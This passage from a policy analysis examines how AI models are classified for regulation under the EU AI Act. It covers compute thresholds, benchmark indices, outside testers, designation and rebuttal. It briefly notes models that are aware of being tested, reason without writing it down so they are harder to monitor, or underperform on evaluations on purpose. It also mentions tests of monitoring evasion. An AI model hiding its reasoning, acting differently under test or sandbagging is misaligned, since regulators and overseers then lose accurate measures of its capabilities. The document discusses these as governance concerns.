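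This evidence is weak because it comes from only four models, all from one company, and the effect of a better base model can't be separated from everything else that differed between them. Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested, and that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. The first two objections are much stronger, and Pachocki had already listed advances outside pre-training among the difficulties with his proposal.

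Comparing models from different companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100, but one divides it into 125 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.5. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared text for all companies.

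They still favour the proposal, with a reasonable third party judging compliance, because even a flawed limit would slow development somewhat and companies could improve it later. They worry more that companies would keep finding better training methods without using them, and could then advance very quickly if the limit was lifted or broken. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add the capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. That combination is harder to game than perplexity alone, though every measure except loss brings back the problem of elicitation.

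### Combining many tests into one index

In the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the EU's Joint Research Centre, Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose an index that could help the Commission decide which models are capable enough for the AI Act's upper tier. The index is based on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

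The method starts with varied benchmarks, such as GPQA-diamond for science and HumanEval for programming. A statistical technique called principal components analysis then finds the weighted combination of scores that captures most of the variation between models. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so this combined score retains much of the information in the separate ones. The regulator picks a reference model, and any model with a combined score at least as high goes in the upper tier.

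Suppose an index gives four benchmarks equal weight and a model scores 80, 60, 70 and 90, for an average of 75. If the threshold is 65, the developer has to lower the model's scores by just over 40 points in total to get under it. Taking all the points from one benchmark would produce conspicuous results, such as 80 in science but 49 in programming. Taking a little over 10 from each would make the model look somewhat weaker overall.

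An index therefore resists tampering with a single test, and a developer can't lower it by rearranging how it trains the model. It offers much less protection when a model underperforms on every test, which weak elicitation tends to cause. Test settings already complicate published comparisons. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic ran its own models with the best internal settings and OpenAI's with the public ones, so the three-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra may partly reflect the difference in settings.

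A general index also doesn't detect narrow dangers. A model trained specially on virology could stay well below the threshold because it is mediocre at mathematics and programming. Like Pacchiardi and colleagues' ability scores, the index would not show whether a model's safeguards had been removed.

Benchmarks also become less useful over time. HumanEval dates from 2021, and a test no longer separates the leading models once they all get nearly full marks. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the method every six months, overseen by a group of experts from several disciplines, and they discuss measures against companies that underperform on purpose. Regular updates also make it harder for a developer to prepare for particular questions, but they can change a model's tier even when the model stays the same.

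### Outside testers

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading models, sometimes before release. It has no product to sell, can apply the same test to competing companies' models, and can draw on secret intelligence about how attackers work. A developer knows far more about its own model, can retrain it for a test and can keep testing throughout development, but it stands to lose from an unwelcome result.

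Volkswagen's cars passed official laboratory tests because the procedure was predictable, and the university engineers found the problem by changing the procedure. Independent testers who followed the official procedure would have missed it. Similarly, a government institute that reran a developer's standard benchmarks would mostly confirm the developer's scores. To find what those benchmarks miss, it has to choose its own tasks and try at least as hard as a serious attacker would.

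That depends on access, which the institute gets by agreement with the companies. An outside tester that receives only the public version of a model, with its refusals and filters on, tests the safeguards and the model's ability together. Google DeepMind has let outside groups turn safety filters down or off, but developers don't always offer this. A tester with only a few days before a release date may also find less than users do over the following months.

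Outsiders can't normally get access to a model that a company uses only internally, whereas anyone can rent a car. Anthropic's strongest model in November scored 186.3 on its capability index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best it had released. According to 机器之心, Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company with access similar to its staff's and could test such models. This would remove much of the developer's advantage in knowledge. The evaluators would still depend on the company for that access, unless a law guaranteed it.

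## Moving the line and allowing for judgement

A fixed threshold goes out of date even if nobody games it. EU negotiators settled on 10²⁵ FLOP in late 2023, when only a few models exceeded it, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Developers have since learned to get more capability from the same amount of computing, and many more of them can afford a training run of that size.

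### Why the line should move both ways

*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, describes two possible purposes for the threshold. Regulators might want to cover every model that reaches a certain level of capability, or only the most advanced models at any given time.

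A compute threshold has to fall over time if it is meant to capture a fixed level of capability. If training efficiency doubles every nine months, it increases by a factor of 16 in the three years to December 2026. A model trained with about 6 × 10²³ FLOP today would then be as capable as one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in late 2023.

If the aim is to cover the most advanced models, the threshold has to rise. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, five times the threshold of 10²⁵. Grok 4, still the largest known training run, took about 50 times the threshold. Keeping the threshold at a fifth of the largest run would put it at 10²⁶ FLOP.

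The two answers differ by a factor of 160, so no single number can serve both aims, and the AI Act doesn't clearly choose between them. According to the current text on the European Commission's web page *Article 51*, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". The Act gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because it makes large training runs cheaper and so brings more firms over the threshold.

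Heim and Koessler add that officials should raise the line if they learn that the models just above it pose little risk. Society can also adapt. A software company that uses the latest AI to find its own security flaws has less to fear from an attacker with a two-year-old model.

### How many models the line covers

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts the number above the EU's threshold.

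| Threshold | Date | Models above it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | Mid-2025 | 33, plus up to 22 uncertain cases | Epoch AI's count |
| 10²⁵ | End of 2028 | 103 to 306 | Forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* |
| 10²⁶ | Start of 2026 | About 10 | Epoch AI's forecast |
| 10²⁶ | Start of 2027 | About 30 (10 to 80 in other scenarios) | Epoch AI's forecast |
| 10²⁶ | Start of 2030 | Over 200 (61 to 528 in other scenarios) | Epoch AI's forecast |

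The forecasts of how many models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP may be too high. Epoch AI's central scenario assumes that the largest training run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, but no known run since July 2025 has been larger than Grok 4's. But the forecasts count only "notable" models, such as highly cited or record-setting ones. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10²³ FLOP and classed only 156 of them as notable. A line that falls far behind the leading models will therefore cover many more models than such a forecast suggests.

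The EU unit that evaluates these models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is nearly two people per model if the upper tier contains 20 models, but about one person for every eight models if it contains 300.

### The campaign to raise the EU threshold

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The only European models on Epoch AI's list of 33 were from the French company Mistral: Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Mistral Large 2 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would leave both in the lower tier. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a prominent voice on AI safety, also supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to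 contest their classification.

Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, reviewed twice a year. They argued that 10²⁵ would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that regulators should focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced. At each review, officials would consider how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved, and how much more efficient training has become.

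The study's projections of how many models would exceed 10²⁵ were very uncertain, ranging from 25 to 2,007 across three dates up to August 2026. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ in mid-2025 would have been a drastic change, because only two of the 25 models with a compute estimate on Epoch AI's list, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, were above it.

The proposal looks worse now than it did in 2025. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models are below 10²⁶, although they are among the most capable in the world. If the threshold were 10²⁶, the Commission would have to bring such models into the upper tier by individual decision.

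Erben and colleagues had said that compute thresholds would become ineffective if developers kept reusing the same pre-trained models and improved them greatly with further training that used little compute. They found no sign of this at the time, but later evidence on reasoning models looks a lot like it. For example, o3 scores far higher than GPT-4o on tests, although the two have almost the same pre-training loss. Compute hasn't completely failed as a measure, because the leading developers still use far more of it than most of their competitors. But this evidence weakens the case for raising the threshold in step with the largest training runs.

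The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that it drafts. It planned to brief governments in September 2025. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

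The amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 did not change the threshold, and the Commission doesn't appear to have adopted a delegated act to change it. The Commission's website still listed the threshold as 10²⁵ in late November.

The Commission would struggle to revise the number twice a year, even if it wanted to. The European Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act and can extend that by another three. An update could therefore take effect just as the next review begins. By then, the largest runs would have doubled in size if they grew at the rate Erben and colleagues expected.

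### What the alternatives cost

Legislators can also change the form of the rule. Every design solves one problem that fixed lines have, but gives firms something new to exploit.

| Design | Problem it reduces | New opening for gaming | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line tied to the largest known run | Growing number of covered models | Exaggerating or hiding a large run | A model's tier can change during training |
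| Scheduled reviews | Drift in either direction | Timing a release around a review | Staff time; drift between reviews |
| Two measures, both required | Duties on harmless models | Staying under whichever limit is cheaper to meet | More dangerous models missed |
| Two measures, either sufficient | Models that one measure misses | Staying under both, which is harder | More models to examine |
| Graduated duties | Large reward for staying just below | More lines to stay below | Several thresholds to keep current |
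| Presumption with rebuttal and override | Mistakes about individual models | Selective evidence and lobbying | Slow, less predictable decisions |

**A line tied to the largest models** would keep the regulator's workload fairly stable. Erben and colleagues give the example of a line at a tenth of the largest known training run. About 11 notable models released in 2030 would be above such a line in Epoch AI's central scenario, with a range of 3 to 56 in its other scenarios.

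With Grok 4 as the reference, the line would be at 5 × 10²⁵. If a company then announced a run of 5 × 10²⁷, the line would jump to 5 × 10²⁶ and every other known model would drop to the lower tier, including that company's own smaller ones. Carrying out that run would cost about $3.5 billion at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, so nobody would do it just to move the line, but overstating a run costs nothing unless someone checks. A company could also keep the line low for its competitors by hiding its largest run.

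The design also fails to reflect progress that comes from sources other than training compute. A line based on known runs would not have moved since July 2025, although models have improved a great deal since then. Erben and colleagues suggest basing the line on the overall trend in training compute, which would reduce the influence of any one company but still would not reflect progress from other sources.

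The effect of using two measures depends on how legislators combine them. If a rule covers only products that exceed both limits, a company can avoid it by staying under one, as Nvidia did when it slowed the links on its A800 chip. If exceeding either limit is enough, the company has to stay under both. Heim and Koessler suggest combining training compute with capability tests, to catch the most capable models, or with the number of users, to catch the most widely used. But test results and user numbers become available late, so they want the initial filter to use something developers can measure before training. The second measure would then correct the result afterwards.

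**Graduated duties** reduce the reward for staying just below a line. In the earlier bicycle example, makers gave up as much as 10 km/h to avoid a single duty costing 200 euros. With four duties of 50 euros each, starting at speeds 5 km/h apart, no maker would give up more than 5 km/h. More makers would adjust their designs, but each by less, and they would sacrifice half as much profit in total.

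For AI models, a first threshold could require a notice and basic tests, and stricter duties could begin at a higher threshold or depend on the test results. Some duties, such as protecting a model against theft, are hard to divide because a partly protected model can still be stolen. The Commission also can't introduce this design by itself, because its delegated power covers only the threshold and the benchmarks and indicators that support it, while the duties are set in the Act.

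### Designation and rebuttal in the AI Act

The EU already uses the last design in the table. The Commission can designate models below 10²⁵ FLOP, and developers of models above that threshold can contest the presumption.

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. It applies the criteria in *Annex XIII* of the Act, which include the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and the number of registered users. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A developer could try to stay under this limit too, but would gain less from doing so because it is only one of several criteria. After a designation, the developer must wait at least six months to request a reassessment and must give new reasons, according to the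 European Commission's *Article 52*.

Rebuttal could relieve much of the pressure to raise the threshold. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 is now far behind the leading models, and its developer could show this with ordinary benchmark scores. The European Commission says it can account for uncertainty and set conditions for a later reassessment.

However, Article 52 allows such arguments only "exceptionally", so its drafters evidently expected a few unusual models rather than a hundred old ones. To handle larger numbers, the Commission could publish a benchmark index score below which it would normally accept a rebuttal, and update that score as the leading models improve. This would save staff time, but it would also give developers a score to stay under.

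It isn't clear whether the Commission has used either procedure. Its guidance explains both but mentions no case of it designating a model or accepting a rebuttal. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which should eventually make designations visible, but it must protect trade secrets when it does so and need not explain why a model is absent. Until there are decided cases, developers can't know how much evidence is enough.

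### Precise rules, broad standards and anti-avoidance clauses

Legal theorists have long compared precise rules, such as a speed limit, with broad standards, such as a duty to drive safely. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow argued that the difference is when officials decide what the law requires. They decide this before people act in the case of a rule, and mostly afterwards, when they judge a case, for a standard. A rule therefore takes more work to write, while a standard takes more work to apply and makes it harder for people to predict how officials will treat them. The extra work of writing a rule is worthwhile when many similar cases will arise.

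Suppose a precise rule costs 5 million euros to develop, and judging a model under a standard costs 200,000 euros more than applying the rule. The rule pays for itself after 25 models. If officials have to rewrite it every six months at the same cost, it has to cover 25 models every six months to break even. On these invented figures, a standard is cheaper for the year's 10 or 20 most advanced models, and a rule is cheaper for the hundreds of less advanced ones.

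A standard should produce less bunching than a numerical threshold, because a developer can aim for 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP but can't confidently aim just below "capabilities equivalent to the most advanced models". However, an honest, cautious developer that doesn't know where the line is will hire lawyers, run extra tests or accept duties it doesn't owe. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, generally favour principles over detailed prescriptions and want the EU to reconsider its compute thresholds, but they accept that principles need official guidance to limit legal uncertainty. Amazon and Microsoft were among their project's supporters.

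Tax law offers a compromise called a general anti-avoidance rule. The precise thresholds stay in force, but the authorities can disregard an artificial arrangement made to get round them. A 2016 EU directive requires every member state to have such a rule for corporate tax. It covers arrangements that lack valid commercial reasons, have a tax advantage as a main purpose and defeat the purpose of the law. Before using Britain's 2013 rule, the tax authority must obtain an independent panel's opinion, and it can act only if the arrangement "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". These conditions protect ordinary tax planning but also limit the rule to fairly blatant schemes.

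A similar anti-avoidance clause in an AI law would work well against some kinds of boundary gaming and badly against others. It would easily catch a company that moved its largest training run to a nominally independent firm for no business reason, or one that split a modification into stages to keep each below a third of the original compute. But a company that distils a small model can truthfully say that small models are cheaper to run, and one that sells longer reasoning can point to customers who pay for it. Distillation and longer reasoning are the more important ways to gain uncounted capability, and the clause would mostly fail to stop them.

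The Commission's designation power avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on the developer's intent. The Commission can put a distilled model in the upper tier if its capabilities are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. For capability thresholds, this seems better than a test of motive like the one for cash deposits.

### Whether a crude filter is good enough

Heim and Koessler want training compute to serve only as a first filter, so they are not very concerned if it catches some harmless models. Regulators can later drop precautions that prove unnecessary. Heim and Koessler also expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would leave time to update the threshold.

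The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues in a 2024 essay, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, that hard-coded thresholds are likely to fail. She says the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so officials can't predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Heim and Koessler reply that her essay raises relevant problems but lacks nuance about what the thresholds are for.

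They are right that a filter doesn't have to measure risk accurately. But their defence works much better for harmless models above the line, which get a second look, than for dangerous ones below it, which may not. According to the European Commission, developers below 10²⁵ don't have to notify it unless it has designated their model. The Commission therefore has to learn about a dangerous small model from benchmarks, the scientific panel, its own requests for information or an incident.

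Events since 2024 support Hooker on fixed numbers. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, although they cited estimates that later enhancements could be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A year later, Heim, Erben and colleagues recommended counting all compute that directly contributes to the final model's parameters, with specific exclusions. They acknowledged that their advice would probably have been different a year earlier. If leading specialists have to change their advice that quickly, a number written into a statute will rarely stay right for long.

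Training compute is still a useful filter because it identifies companies that can afford very large projects, and a regulator that knows who they are can ask about all their models. But the filter can't show that a model below the line is safe.

Discretion addresses several of Hooker's objections. Officials can regulate an unusually capable small model, exempt an outdated large one and respond to a new training method before legislators have heard of it. But they still need a way to choose which models to examine, and discretion makes the shortage of staff worse, because deciding each case takes expert time and the decision can be challenged in court.

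Allowing for judgement also makes lobbying more worthwhile. A fixed numerical limit leaves no room for exceptions, but when officials can use judgement, a company can press them to accept a weak rebuttal or delay a designation. The American government's letter restricting Nvidia's H20 chip closed a gap in the written formula, but the government reversed that decision within months. Published reasons and deadlines would limit such pressure, as would an independent panel like the one in British tax law.

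Delay hurts developers above the threshold and helps those below it. A developer above 10²⁵ has the upper tier's duties while the Commission considers its rebuttal, so it has a strong reason to supply good evidence quickly. A developer below the threshold has none of those duties until the Commission designates its model, so it benefits from prolonging the argument. With 36 people evaluating models, long delays are likely. This is a good reason to keep the threshold fairly low and make rebuttal easy, instead of raising it to 10²⁶ and relying on designation to cover the models that the higher threshold misses.
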